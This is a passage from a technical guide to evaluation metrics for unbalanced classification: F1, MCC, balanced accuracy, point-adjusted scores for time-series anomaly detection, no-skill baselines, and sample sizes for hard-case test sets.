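When positives are common, the area under the precision-recall curve has the same flaw as F1. On set B, with spam as the positive class, assigning scores at random gives an area of about 0.99.

### What random predictions score

*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* tested four metrics on random predictions, with 100 runs at each class ratio from 99% positives to 1%. As positives became more common, F1 rose to roughly 0.7 and the precision-recall area rose almost in line with prevalence. On an image test in which nine classes out of ten count as anomalies, random predictions have a precision-recall area of 0.90. The ROC area and MCC stayed at their no-skill values on average. (The paper rescales MCC to run from 0 to 1, so the 0.5 that it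 reports is an ordinary MCC of 0.)

The ROC area varied more between runs than F1 and MCC did. At the most extreme class ratios, runs with a ROC area above 0.5 exceeded it by up to 0.25 on average, so a random method could score 0.75 by luck. F1 and MCC typically varied by less than 0.05.

The ROC area can still be reliable on an unbalanced test set, because its reliability depends much more on the number of items in the rarer class than on the ratio between the classes. A test with a single positive item would produce an excess of 0.25, because the ROC area of random scores is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Set A is as unbalanced as the most extreme case in the study, but it has 100 positives, so the standard deviation of the ROC area under random scores is only about 0.03.

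Good MCC scores become nearly impossible at extreme ratios. The 95% filter has an MCC of 0.90 on a balanced test, 0.38 with 1% positives and 0.13 with 0.1%. A filter with considerable skill can therefore have a low MCC on very unbalanced data, so MCC values from test sets with different prevalence aren't comparable either.

### When the rare cases are a subgroup

None of these metrics helps on set C. The keyword rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.990, an MCC of 0.980 and a P4 of 0.990, even though it misses every disguised message. The area under its ROC curve is also 0.990, because this area equals balanced accuracy for a rule that gives only yes-or-no answers.

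Metrics that balance the classes change how much the positives count relative to the negatives, but the disguised messages in set C remain 2% of the positives under any such weighting. The classes in set C are also already balanced. Calculating precision at another base rate doesn't help either, because the formula keeps recall fixed at 0.98, which assumes that 2% of spam will always be disguised.

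The score changes only if the evaluator treats the disguised messages as a separate group. The rule correctly classifies all of the obvious spam, none of the disguised spam and all of the ordinary mail. The plain average of these figures is 0.667, and their geometric mean is 0. The recall of 0 on disguised messages is more informative than either, but all three measures require the hard cases to be labelled in advance. Without those labels, rescaling F1 against the keyword rule at least shows whether a new filter does something the rule can't.

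### Why there is no agreed default

Several authors have nevertheless argued for one metric as the default. *Balanced Accuracy* makes its case for a specific job, choosing a language model to act as a judge that counts how often other models misbehave. If a model's true rate of violations is x, a judge will on average report

reported rate = recall × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

The gap between two models' reported rates is J times the gap between their true rates. A judge with a J of 0.6 shrinks a gap of 10 percentage points to 6. This shrinkage is the same at any prevalence because J doesn't depend on prevalence.

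The paper supports this with 100,000 simulated contests, each with three judges and five models to rank. Picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of the models 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation left out MCC. It also drew recall and false-alarm rates uniformly from 0 to 1, so half of the judges were worse than chance, which is unlikely in practice.

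MCC would have been an interesting rival, because the size of the gap isn't all that matters. The gap also has to stand out from sampling noise, and a judge that raises many false alarms adds noise. If b is the share of items that a judge flags, then

MCC = J × √(π(1 − π) / (b(1 − b)))

The noise in a reported rate b is proportional to √(b(1 − b)), so MCC measures how clearly a judge can detect small gaps between models at a given prevalence.

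This changes the reading of the paper's first example, which has 1,000 responses and a violation rate of 8.3%.

| | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.427 |
| Judge B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.423 |

*Balanced Accuracy* says that Judge A is the correct choice and that F1 ranks the wrong judge higher. By the formula above, the two judges are almost equally good at detecting a small difference between models. Judge A would be better if violations were more common, but at a rate of 2%, Judge B would be slightly better because its false alarms add less noise.

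The best-known advocates of MCC are Chicco and Jurman, who compared it with F1 and accuracy in 2020. Opitz quotes their conclusion that all scientific communities should prefer it. The appeal of MCC is easiest to see from another way of writing it:

MCC = √(precision × recall × specificity × negative predictive value) − √(product of the four matching error rates)

MCC can therefore be close to 1 only if all four measures are high. The 95% filter on set A has a balanced accuracy of 0.95 but an MCC of 0.38, because its precision is 0.16. The objections to MCC are that it depends on prevalence and has no simple interpretation as a proportion. Opitz adds that an extra error can sometimes raise both MCC and kappa. *Balanced Accuracy* rejects kappa because kappa was designed to measure how far two annotators agree, and correcting for chance agreement is irrelevant when the true labels are known.

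*We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) argues for informedness, which is J extended to any number of classes. If a model reliably gets half of the questions right and guesses the rest at the class rates, its informedness is 0.5 whatever the class balance. Its accuracy on a balanced two-class test would be 0.75. In the paper's tests, a translation system that ignores whether the user wants formal or informal German had an accuracy of 50% and an informedness of 0.

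This version of informedness can hide poor performance on rare cases, though. On a set of questions about images, with 5,336 possible answers, one model had an informedness of 65% but a macro F1 of 11%, because it did well on popular answers and badly on obscure ones. The paper says macro F1 penalises the model "harshly and unfairly", but that penalty is useful to someone who wants to know how the model does on obscure answers.

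The paper's definition also differs slightly from J, and the paper acknowledges that always guessing the most common class may not score 0. In one of its two-class tests, a model has an accuracy of 56.3% and an informedness of −43.1%. Under the formula for J, both figures could be right only if about 99% of the items belonged to one class, but the test is far more balanced than that. Anyone using a ready-made implementation should first check that a constant baseline scores 0.

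Opitz does not name a best metric but compares them on five properties, including that a correct answer never lowers the score and that the score does not change with prevalence. Average recall over the classes, which is balanced accuracy when there are two, is the only common metric with all five. Even so, it can hide uneven performance. In a 2017 competition on the sentiment of tweets, one of the two joint winners had recalls of 88%, 51% and 65% on the three classes. A lower-ranked system had recalls of 70%, 64% and 67% and higher accuracy, and it would have placed above that winner on the geometric mean of the recalls.

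Few organisers explain their choice of metric. Opitz examined 42 papers describing recent language-processing competitions. About one in ten gave a sensible argument for its metric, and nearly three quarters gave no argument or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Fewer than a quarter gave the metric's formula.

The arguments for each default are sound for its intended use. Balanced accuracy and J suit comparisons across test sets with different prevalence. MCC is a reasonable single number when the test set has the same prevalence as real use. None of these metrics replaces a separate score for a rare subgroup.

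| Situation | Main metric | Report beside it | Misleading alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negatives are rare | Balanced accuracy or J | F1 with the rare class as positive | F1 with the common class as positive |
| Positives are rare and people must check each alert | Precision at the expected base rate, with recall | F1 or MCC at that base rate | Balanced accuracy, ROC area |
| Users tolerate only a fixed rate of false alarms | Recall at that rate | Number of negatives in the test set | Any average over all thresholds |
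| Nobody has chosen a threshold | ROC area | Partial ROC area at low false-alarm rates | Precision-recall area across different test sets |
| The hard cases are a subgroup within a class | Recall or specificity on that subgroup | Overall score, rescaled against a skipping baseline | Every metric computed from the overall confusion matrix |

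## Test the metric with methods that have no skill

A formula gives the no-skill score for F1 and the other standard metrics. Many fields use more elaborate metrics, whose no-skill scores are hard to guess from their definitions. A designer can find these scores by running random, constant and empty predictions (empty ones flag nothing) through the scoring code. This takes minutes and needs only the labels. It is best done before scoring any real system, because an F1 of 0.95 can be mistaken for success when random flags also score 0.95.

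Anomaly detectors flag the moments when something is wrong in a time series, which is a sequence of measurements such as the load on a server every minute. For years, many researchers scored these detectors with a version of F1 that can give random flags a nearly perfect score.

### Point adjustment

Faults usually last for a while, so the labels mark whole stretches of time points as anomalous. Ordinary F1 scores each point separately. If a detector raises one alarm during a two-hour fault, it gets one true positive and a false negative for every other point in the stretch. That seems harsh, because an operator who received the alarm would look at the data and find the whole fault.

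Xu and others introduced a correction for this in 2018, known as point adjustment. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, list more than a dozen papers that used it. It works as follows:

1. The detector flags some points.
2. The evaluator checks whether each anomalous stretch contains at least one flag.
3. If it does, every point in the stretch counts as flagged.
4. Flags on normal points stay as they are, and the evaluator calculates F1.

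Suppose a series has 100,000 points, including 20 anomalous stretches of 500 points each, so 10% of the points are anomalous. A random detector flags each point with 1% probability. On average it flags 100 anomalous points and 900 normal ones. It misses a stretch completely only if it flags none of the 500 points, which has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.0066. Point adjustment therefore counts 99.3% of the anomalous points as detected.

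| | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 100 | 900 | 9,900 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| After adjustment | 9,934 | 900 | 66 | 0.917 | 0.993 | 0.954 |

Nine out of ten flags are still false alarms, but the adjustment has raised precision to 0.92, which Sørbø and Ruocco identify as the flaw. An operator needs only one alarm to find the fault, which justifies a high recall but not a change in precision. Combining the precision from before the adjustment with the recall from after it would give an F1 of 0.182, the same as flagging everything. Sørbø and Ruocco recommend a similar metric, the composite F-score, which combines the precision of individual points with the share of stretches found.

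The size of the problem depends on how long the anomalies last. If each stretch has L points and the detector flags a share q of all points, it finds a share r = 1 − (1 − q)ᴸ of the stretches, and

F1 after adjustment ≈ 2πr / (π + πr + (1 − π)q)

With 10% anomalous points and random flags on 1% of points, this gives:

| Length of each stretch | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after adjustment | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.532 | 0.735 | 0.954 |

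Sørbø and Ruocco point out that the anomalies in Xu's own data were very short compared with those in some datasets that other researchers later scored the same way. The correction did little harm on Xu's data but became a serious problem on those later datasets.

Flagging every point or flagging none would not have revealed it. The first scores 0.182 with or without adjustment, and the second scores 0. A guesser does best here by flagging slightly less than 1% of the points, unlike with ordinary F1.

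### Random scores against published detectors

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* that this had distorted published results. They compared random anomaly scores with seven published detectors on five standard datasets from water plants, spacecraft and servers. According to Sørbø and Ruocco's summary, random scores could beat the state of the art on most of the common datasets after point adjustment.

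Kim and colleagues also found that an untrained neural network did about as well as the published detectors even without point adjustment, so the metric was not the only problem. They proposed the untrained network as a baseline that any new detector should beat.

Some of these problems persist. In October 2026, Zhong, Yu and colleagues warned in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* that widely used metrics inflate scores.

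### Three kinds of repair

Kim and colleagues proposed **PA%K**, which adjusts a stretch only if the detector has flagged at least K% of it. With K = 20, a stretch of 500 points needs 100 flags. The random detector above flags only about five points in each stretch, so PA%K adjusts none of them and the detector's F1 stays at 0.018.

However, a guesser can raise its score by flagging more points. If it flags 24% of them, about 98% of the stretches pass the 20% requirement, and F1 is about 0.47. With K = 50, flagging 55% of the points gives an F1 of about 0.29. On this series, guessing can therefore score much lower under PA%K than under point adjustment, but still higher than under ordinary F1. A drawback of a high K is that a detector gets no credit for raising one brief, useful alarm.

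**Affiliation F1** gives credit for near misses. It divides the timeline into zones, one around each anomaly. Precision depends on how far each flagged point is from the anomaly in its zone, and recall on how far each anomalous point is from the nearest flag. Both convert distance into the probability of doing better than a random prediction.

Methods with no skill can score high on affiliation F1. A random flag is closer to the anomaly than another random flag about half the time, so random flags have a precision of about 0.5. If there are many of them, every anomalous point has one nearby, and recall is almost 1. F1 is then about 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) measured a median of 0.68 for single no-skill attempts on real data, so an affiliation F1 of 0.75 is a weak result.

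**Buffered areas** are areas under the ROC or precision-recall curve, calculated with points just outside an anomalous stretch labeled as partly anomalous. The weight of these points falls from 1 at the edge of the stretch to 0.71 at the end of a buffer. Volume under the surface (VUS) averages the area over many buffer lengths, and is called VUS-ROC or VUS-PR depending on the curve.

Longer buffers help random scores too. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the average VUS-PR of a random score rose from 0.03 without buffers to 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 points. The paper proposes an alternative, AutoVUS, which gives each anomaly and detector the buffer with the largest gain over a random score. Under AutoVUS, the random score got 0.04.

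The correction can reverse a ranking. In one of their examples, a detector called LOF reacts only near the three anomalies, while another called SAND fluctuates throughout and raises a false alarm. SAND scores higher than LOF on VUS-PR (0.689 to 0.608) but lower on AutoVUS (0.261 to 0.605).

*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 metrics with four real detectors and three kinds of random prediction. The table gives average scores for some of the metrics.

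| Metric | Real detectors | Random predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F1 | 0.690 | 0.057 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.842 | 0.433 |
| PA%K | 0.741 | 0.077 |
| Affiliation F1 | 0.840 | 0.593 |
| VUS-PR | 0.668 | 0.061 |
| Segment-wise F1 | 0.559 | 0.051 |
| NAB score | 0.297 | 0.293 |

The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB) score, which rewards early alarms, barely separates real detectors from random ones. Yang and colleagues also added more and more errors to correct answers, and the NAB score tended to rise as the predictions got worse, with a rank correlation of −0.55 between score and quality.

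Sørbø and Ruocco point out that flagging every point gives a perfect segment-wise F1, which counts each stretch as one item. The flags form one long stretch that overlaps every anomaly, so there are no misses and no false alarms. The table doesn't show this flaw because all three kinds of random prediction flagged only about as many points as were anomalous. A designer should therefore try both random flags, which reveal the flaw in point adjustment, and a constant prediction, which reveals the one in segment-wise F1.

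### Reporting the best of several attempts

Much of the evidence that the repaired metrics resist random scores came from the people who proposed them. In July 2026, Lyu, who had proposed none of them, tried to make them fail on six benchmarks. The main benchmark, the UCR Anomaly Archive, has 250 series with one anomaly each. In the median series, 0.34% of the points are anomalous.

The attacks used no information about where the anomalies were. They included independent noise, random walks (in which each value is the previous one plus a random step), single spikes at random places, regular spikes and a constant score. Each series had 41 attempts, ten of each random type and one constant. An attempt succeeded if it reached at least 90% of the best score from six real detectors. Lyu called a metric gameable if attempts succeeded on at least a quarter of the series.

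With a single random attempt, none of the repaired metrics was gameable on any benchmark, but the results changed when Lyu counted only the best of several attempts. The table shows the share of UCR series on which the best attempt succeeded.

| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 | Attempts needed to reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 3 |
| ROC area, one buffer length | 5% | 27% | 64% | 9 |
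| ROC area, no buffer | 4% | 25% | 60% | 11 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 11 |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% | Not reached |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% | Not reached |
| Precision-recall area, no buffer | 2% | 5% | 8% | Not reached |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | Not reached |

Affiliation F1 was meant to replace point-adjusted F1, but with the best of 41 attempts it did even worse. The figure for point-adjusted F1 was about 76%.

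Simple probability explains part of this pattern. If each attempt has the same chance p of success on every series, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For affiliation F1, with p = 0.11, this gives 69% for ten attempts and 99% for 41, close to what Lyu found. For VUS-ROC it gives 34% and 81%, somewhat above the actual figures. For VUS-PR it gives 18% and 56%, but the actual figures are 5% and 8%. The successes on VUS-PR therefore mostly recur on the same few series, where the real detectors typically scored close to zero too, rather than accumulating by luck with more attempts.

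ROC area is vulnerable because each series has only one anomaly. A random walk stays high for long periods, and if one of these periods covers the anomaly, the ROC area can be close to 1. Precision-recall area still stays low, because the walk is usually also high in many other places, where almost all points are normal.

One precision-recall metric, the area with a single buffer length, did fail. The best no-skill attempt succeeded on 52% of the UCR series. Lyu excludes this metric from the general conclusion because the real detectors scored badly on those series. But the strongest attack was usually the constant score, which doesn't depend on luck, and the median score of the best no-skill attempt was 0.51, the same as for the best real detector. A plausible cause is the way some programs draw the curve. A constant score gives only two points, a precision of 1 at zero recall (by convention)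 and a precision of π at full recall, and the area under a straight line between them is about 0.5. Whatever the cause, running a constant score through the code would have revealed the problem immediately.

Results on the other benchmarks mostly matched those on UCR, although PSM had only one series, too few for a success rate. On SMD, which contains server measurements, even the best of 41 attempts rarely succeeded on affiliation F1 or the ROC metrics, because the real detectors did well there. On NAB, which supplies data as well as a score, VUS-PR and both versions of PA%K became gameable at 41 attempts, with success on 25% to 29% of the series. This may be partly because about 10% of the points in the median NAB series are anomalous, the same share as in the worked example, where a guesser reached 0.47 on PA%K.

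The six real detectors Lyu tested were fairly simple, so random attempts might succeed less often against stronger ones. Repeated attempts would still be a problem, because a neural network's results depend on its random seed, and an author who trains ten networks and reports the best one gets a similar boost from luck. Lyu recommends that authors report how many seeds they tried. A fair comparison also requires giving the random baseline the same number of attempts.

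### Formal properties

A different way to check a metric is to state the properties it should have and then prove whether it has them. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) defines nine such properties. For example, a detector should score higher if it finds one more anomaly, raises fewer false alarms, raises its alarm earlier or avoids repeated alarms for the same fault, provided everything else specified in the property's definition stays the same. The score also should not depend on when false alarms occur within a normal period.

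They proved that none of 37 existing metrics has all nine properties. Ordinary F1 and point-adjusted F1 each have three, and affiliation F1 has none. Some failures are minor. For example, ordinary F1 fails the requirement that an extra false positive must lower the score, but only when the detector has found nothing and F1 is already 0.

Having more of these nine properties doesn't keep a metric from giving random predictions high scores, because none of the properties concerns how random predictions score. Point-adjusted F1 has as many of them as ordinary F1, but random flags can score 0.95 on point-adjusted F1 and 0.02 on ordinary F1.

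Wagner and colleagues also designed a metric with all nine properties, called LARM. It gives less than 1 point in total for finding anomalies and subtracts at least 2 for each false alarm. A detector that finds every anomaly but raises one false alarm therefore scores below −1, which is worse than the 0 given to a detector that flags nothing.

They acknowledge that this is too strict for some uses and offer a second version, ALARM, in which each anomaly found offsets a chosen number of false alarms, by default two. Suppose a detector finds 18 of 20 faults and raises 60 false alarms that don't overlap any fault. Its score is about 18 − 60/2, or −12, which is still worse than the empty prediction. That ranking may be right when a fault is a minor nuisance, but not in a chemical plant where a missed fault can cause an explosion. Scoring an empty prediction shows the designer how the metric weighs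 missed faults against false alarms.

### A test procedure for any metric

1. Take the labels of the real test set and the exact code that will score real systems, including any adjustment and any search for the best threshold.
2. Score an empty prediction and one that flags everything. If the metric accepts scores instead of labels, try a constant score as well.
3. Score random flags at many rates, from about 0.1% to 90%. In the worked example, point adjustment is weakest when a guesser flags just under 1% of points, and PA%K with K = 20 when it flags about 24%, so testing one rate is not enough. For time series, add random walks, because real detectors often produce smooth scores too.
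4. Repeat each random method at least 100 times. Record the average, and also the best of N attempts, where N is the number of seeds or settings that developers of real systems are likely to try.
5. Score the correct answers, then copies with more and more errors. The score should start at its maximum and fall steadily. For time series, also shift the correct answers in time. Lyu found that affiliation F1 stayed near the level of the best real detectors even when the shift was four times the length of a typical anomaly.
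6. Compare the highest no-skill score with that of a good real system, once one is available. If it reaches 90% of the real score, which was Lyu's cutoff, choose another metric or fix the test set.
7. Run the simplest method that does use the input, such as a keyword rule or an untrained network. On set C, balanced accuracy passes all the earlier steps but fails this one.

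## Build a test set with enough hard cases

No metric can make up for a shortage of hard cases. A random sample of 1,500 messages from set C would contain about 15 disguised ones, so a filter that catches five of them may be no worse than one that catches eight, because the difference could be due to chance. The test set's designer has to decide what counts as hard, then collect far more hard cases than a random sample would contain.

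### Ways to define a hard case

The most transparent way is to name the difficult types before anyone runs a model. For set C, the designer might define a disguised message as spam that imitates a personal reply or an invoice, and annotators would mark every message that fits. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests safety filters this way. It draws more than 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules from over 150 published policies, and uses language models to write prompts that break the rules and harmless prompts on the same topics. Scores differed widely between domains. LlamaGuard 4, Meta's filter, had an F1 of 0.84 on cybersecurity but 0.05 on rules from the EU AI Act. This approach misses any difficult type the designer didn't think of.

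Disagreement among annotators is a second possible sign of difficulty. In the validation sets of MNLI and SNLI, which test whether one sentence follows from another, five people labelled each item, and an item stayed in if at least three of them agreed. A designer could count items with a three-to-two vote as hard. This method needs no model, but people may also disagree because an item is ambiguous or because some of them were careless. It also misses items that are easy for people but hard for machines, such as a disguised message that any reader would recognise as a scam.

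The quickest way to collect hard cases is to run a simple method, such as the keyword rule, and keep whatever it gets wrong. This definition is circular, because the rule then scores 0 on the hard cases by construction, even if its errors are a random selection of messages that aren't difficult. The circularity does little harm if the rule serves only as a floor, but it is misleading to present the 0 as a finding or to use these cases to compare the rule with other methods.

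Similar methods are at a disadvantage too. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used 18 language models in turn to remove easy items from four test sets. For each model, they trained many weak classifiers on its internal representations and discarded the items that most of these classifiers got right. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on what remained after filtering with the strongest model. (Guessing scores about 33%.)

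Filtering with a model nearly always lowered that model's own rank, usually by several places. The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter, partly because filtering left their scores close together. Stronger filtering models left a larger share of items on which annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

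The same bias can arise when people write the items. In two rounds of the ANLI test, writers tried to fool the model RoBERTa-large, which then scored markedly below chance on the items they produced. A model that lacked the ability would score at about chance, so a lower score is a sign of how the writers selected the items.

A designer can avoid the circularity by using a method's failures only to suggest types of hard case. If most of the messages that the keyword rule misses are fake invoices, the designer can name "fake invoice" as a type in advance, then collect new fake invoices without checking which ones the rule misses. The rule can now score above 0, so its score is informative. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) similarly treats groups found by searching through a language model's errors as candidates that still need confirmation.

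### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known evidence that rare subgroups can go unnoticed within a class. To find these subgroups, a radiologist labelled types named in advance, looked for patterns in a model's errors, or used an algorithm to cluster similar images.

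The first method showed that a model's recall was 0.981 on all hip fractures but only 0.900 on the 38 subtle ones. The second revealed a more dangerous problem in a model that detects collapsed lungs. Its ROC area was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for patients without one. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may be at risk. This was hard to see from the overall ROC area of 0.87 because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain.

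Clustering would also have pointed to the drains, which appeared in 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors and 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, however, clustering did not separate the subgroups that the radiologist had found.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) trained models to do well on their worst group instead of on average. This failed at first because large networks fit every group's training data perfectly and did badly only on new examples from some groups. With stronger limits on overfitting, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. The method requires groups defined in advance, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that such methods generally need group labels or some approximation of them.

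*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applied clustering to a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across 15 groups found by clustering.

Part of this wider range is circular, because the clustering used the model's predictions. The worst group consists mainly of images that the model called positive, so its high recall (0.98) and low specificity (0.02) are expected. Other groups are more informative. One contained many patients with pacemakers, and retraining the model to do better on that group raised balanced accuracy on known pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement could be due to chance.

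### Worst-group scores are unreliable when groups are small

The lowest score among a test set's labelled subgroups usually understates the system's accuracy on that subgroup, because the scores are noisy. If a system's true accuracy is 80% in each of ten subgroups, and each has 100 items, the lowest observed accuracy will be about 74% on average.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found several ways this affects published results. They studied programs that search for better language-model prompts and report the improvement in the model's worst-group score. On a test of toxic comments with eight groups, the best of 36 prompts scored 1.9 points higher than the original. By resampling the test items, they estimated that the best of 36 would gain 2.7 points by luck even if none were really better.

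Splitting a test into more groups also makes real improvements harder to detect. On MultiNLI (MNLI), 17 of 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the original prompt on the whole test. When Marchenko and Somov divided the same answers into ten random groups and compared worst-group scores, typically none of the 22 prompts was significantly better.

The worst-group score can also understate progress. On a test in six languages, one prompt raised the score on Amharic, originally the worst language, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points. Choosing the group in advance and tracking its score avoids this problem, provided the group has enough items for a reliable score.

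### How many hard cases are enough

The uncertainty of a system's score on the hard cases depends on how many hard cases there are, regardless of how large the rest of the test set is. For a 95% interval of plus or minus d, the required number is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the true share of hard cases that the system gets right. If p is unknown, the cautious choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n, as *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. An interval of plus or minus 5 points then takes 385 hard cases. If 1% of items are hard, as in set C, a designer who samples at random needs about 38,500 items to find that many.

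| Width of the interval | Hard cases needed | Random items needed if 1% are hard |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 9,700 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 38,500 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 106,800 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 240,100 |

This formula is useful for planning but works badly for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. For a system that gets 20 out of 20 hard cases right, it gives an interval of 100% plus or minus zero. The Wilson interval, which Bissoto and colleagues calculate for each subgroup, avoids this:

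(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share and z is 1.96.

| Example | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect score on a tiny set | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| Subtle hip fractures | about 34 of 38 | 76% to 96% |
| Benign prompts that Mamba cleared in the jailbreak test | 58 of 100 | 48% to 67% |
| The same share on a larger set | 223 of 385 | 53% to 63% |

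Comparing two systems also takes many hard cases. Suppose that, out of 100 hard cases, the first system solves 20 that the second misses, and the second solves 10 that the first misses. The first leads by 10 points, but McNemar's test gives p = 0.10, so the lead could easily be luck. With 400 hard cases and the same proportions, p would be below 0.001.

### Items that come in groups

These calculations treat the items as independent, but a designer who needs 385 hard cases may write 77 and make five versions of each. A filter that recognises one version will probably recognise the others, so the extra versions add less information than new cases would.

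A standard approximation multiplies the required number of items by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. It is 0 if the items are independent and 1 if all items in a group succeed or fail together. With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 385 hard cases are then worth only about 128 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±5 points to almost ±9. Restoring it to ±5 would take 1,155 items in 231 groups.

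Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, describe a method that doesn't require an estimate of ρ. It adds up the results within each group and treats the groups as the independent units. For the share of correct answers p, the standard error is

√(sum over groups of (number correct − p × number of items)²) / total number of items

Suppose 100 hard cases consist of 20 groups of five, and a filter gets every item right in 12 groups and every item wrong in the other 8. Its score is 60%, an average of 3 correct per group. Each successful group adds (5 − 3)² = 4 to the sum of squares and each failed group adds (0 − 3)² = 9, for a total of 120. The standard error is therefore √120 / 100, or about 0.11, which gives an interval of about ±21 points. Treating all 100 items as independent would give a standard error of 0.05 and an interval of about ±10 points, which is too narrow.

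The same method works for F1. It squares 2TP − F1 × (2TP + FP + FN) for each group, using that group's counts and the overall F1, then adds up the squares and divides the square root of the sum by 2TP + FP + FN for the whole test. In simulations by Hong and colleagues, the corrected intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, while intervals that ignored the groups were too narrow. The method relies on having many groups, so the corrected interval is still rough with only 20.

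If the items are independent, this formula gives a standard error of only 0.001 for the keyword rule's F1 on set C. So a filter's F1 can be measured very precisely while its recall on the 100 disguised messages is uncertain by 10 points in either direction.

### Oversample the hard cases and then reweight them

Going through 38,500 random messages is wasteful if the designer can find disguised spam more directly, for example from user complaints. The designer can then oversample, or include more hard cases than occur naturally, and use weights to restore the natural mix.

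Suppose set C has the same mix of messages as users' mail, and the designer draws 500 messages of each kind from a larger collection to test a filter. The weight of each kind is its count in set C divided by its count in the test.

| Kind of message | Number in set C | Number tested | Weight | Errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious spam | 4,900 | 500 | 9.8 | 5 | 49 |
| Disguised spam | 100 | 500 | 0.2 | 250 | 50 |
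| Ordinary mail | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

Without weights, TP is 495 + 250 = 745, FN is 255 and FP is 5, so F1 is 1,490 / 1,750, or 0.85. With weights, TP is 495 × 9.8 + 250 × 0.2 = 4,901, FN is 99 and FP is 50, so F1 is 9,802 / 9,951, or 0.985.

The weighted F1 estimates how well the filter would do on users' current mail. The unweighted F1 estimates how well it would do if two thirds of all mail were spam and half of that spam were disguised. That mix is unrealistic, but it makes the score much more sensitive to performance on disguised messages. The filter catches 50% of those messages, which neither score shows directly.

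| Method | Unweighted F1 | Weighted F1 | Recall on disguised spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "spam" | 0.800 | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| Keyword rule | 0.667 | 0.990 | 0 |
| The filter | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.50 |

Oversampling raised the F1 of "always spam" from 0.667 to 0.800 because two thirds of the test messages are now spam. A designer who oversamples hard positives should add negatives too, or at least recalculate the trivial baseline's F1. "Always spam" also has perfect recall on the disguised messages, so recall on those messages should be reported with the false-alarm rate.

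The filter has a lower weighted F1 than the keyword rule, although it catches half of the disguised spam. Its ten errors on obvious spam and ordinary mail carry about twice the total weight of its 250 errors on disguised spam. Because those ten errors affect the score so much, the weighted F1 is uncertain by about ±0.006, and the small gap between the two methods may be due to chance.

Once the designer has an error rate for each kind of message, they can calculate F1 for a different mix without further testing. In the next table, spam and ordinary mail stay equally common, and only the share of spam that is disguised changes.

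| Share of spam that is disguised | 2% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.947 | 0.667 |
| The filter | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.965 | 0.849 |

The filter overtakes the keyword rule when about 4% of spam is disguised. A designer who doesn't know the true share can report this crossover point instead of relying on a single guess.

### F1 at a reference prevalence

A simpler adjustment reweights only the two classes. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, introduced it as calibrated F1, which is the F1 that a method would have if a chosen share π₀ of the items were positive. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write it in counts:

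F1 at π₀ = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN), where c = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

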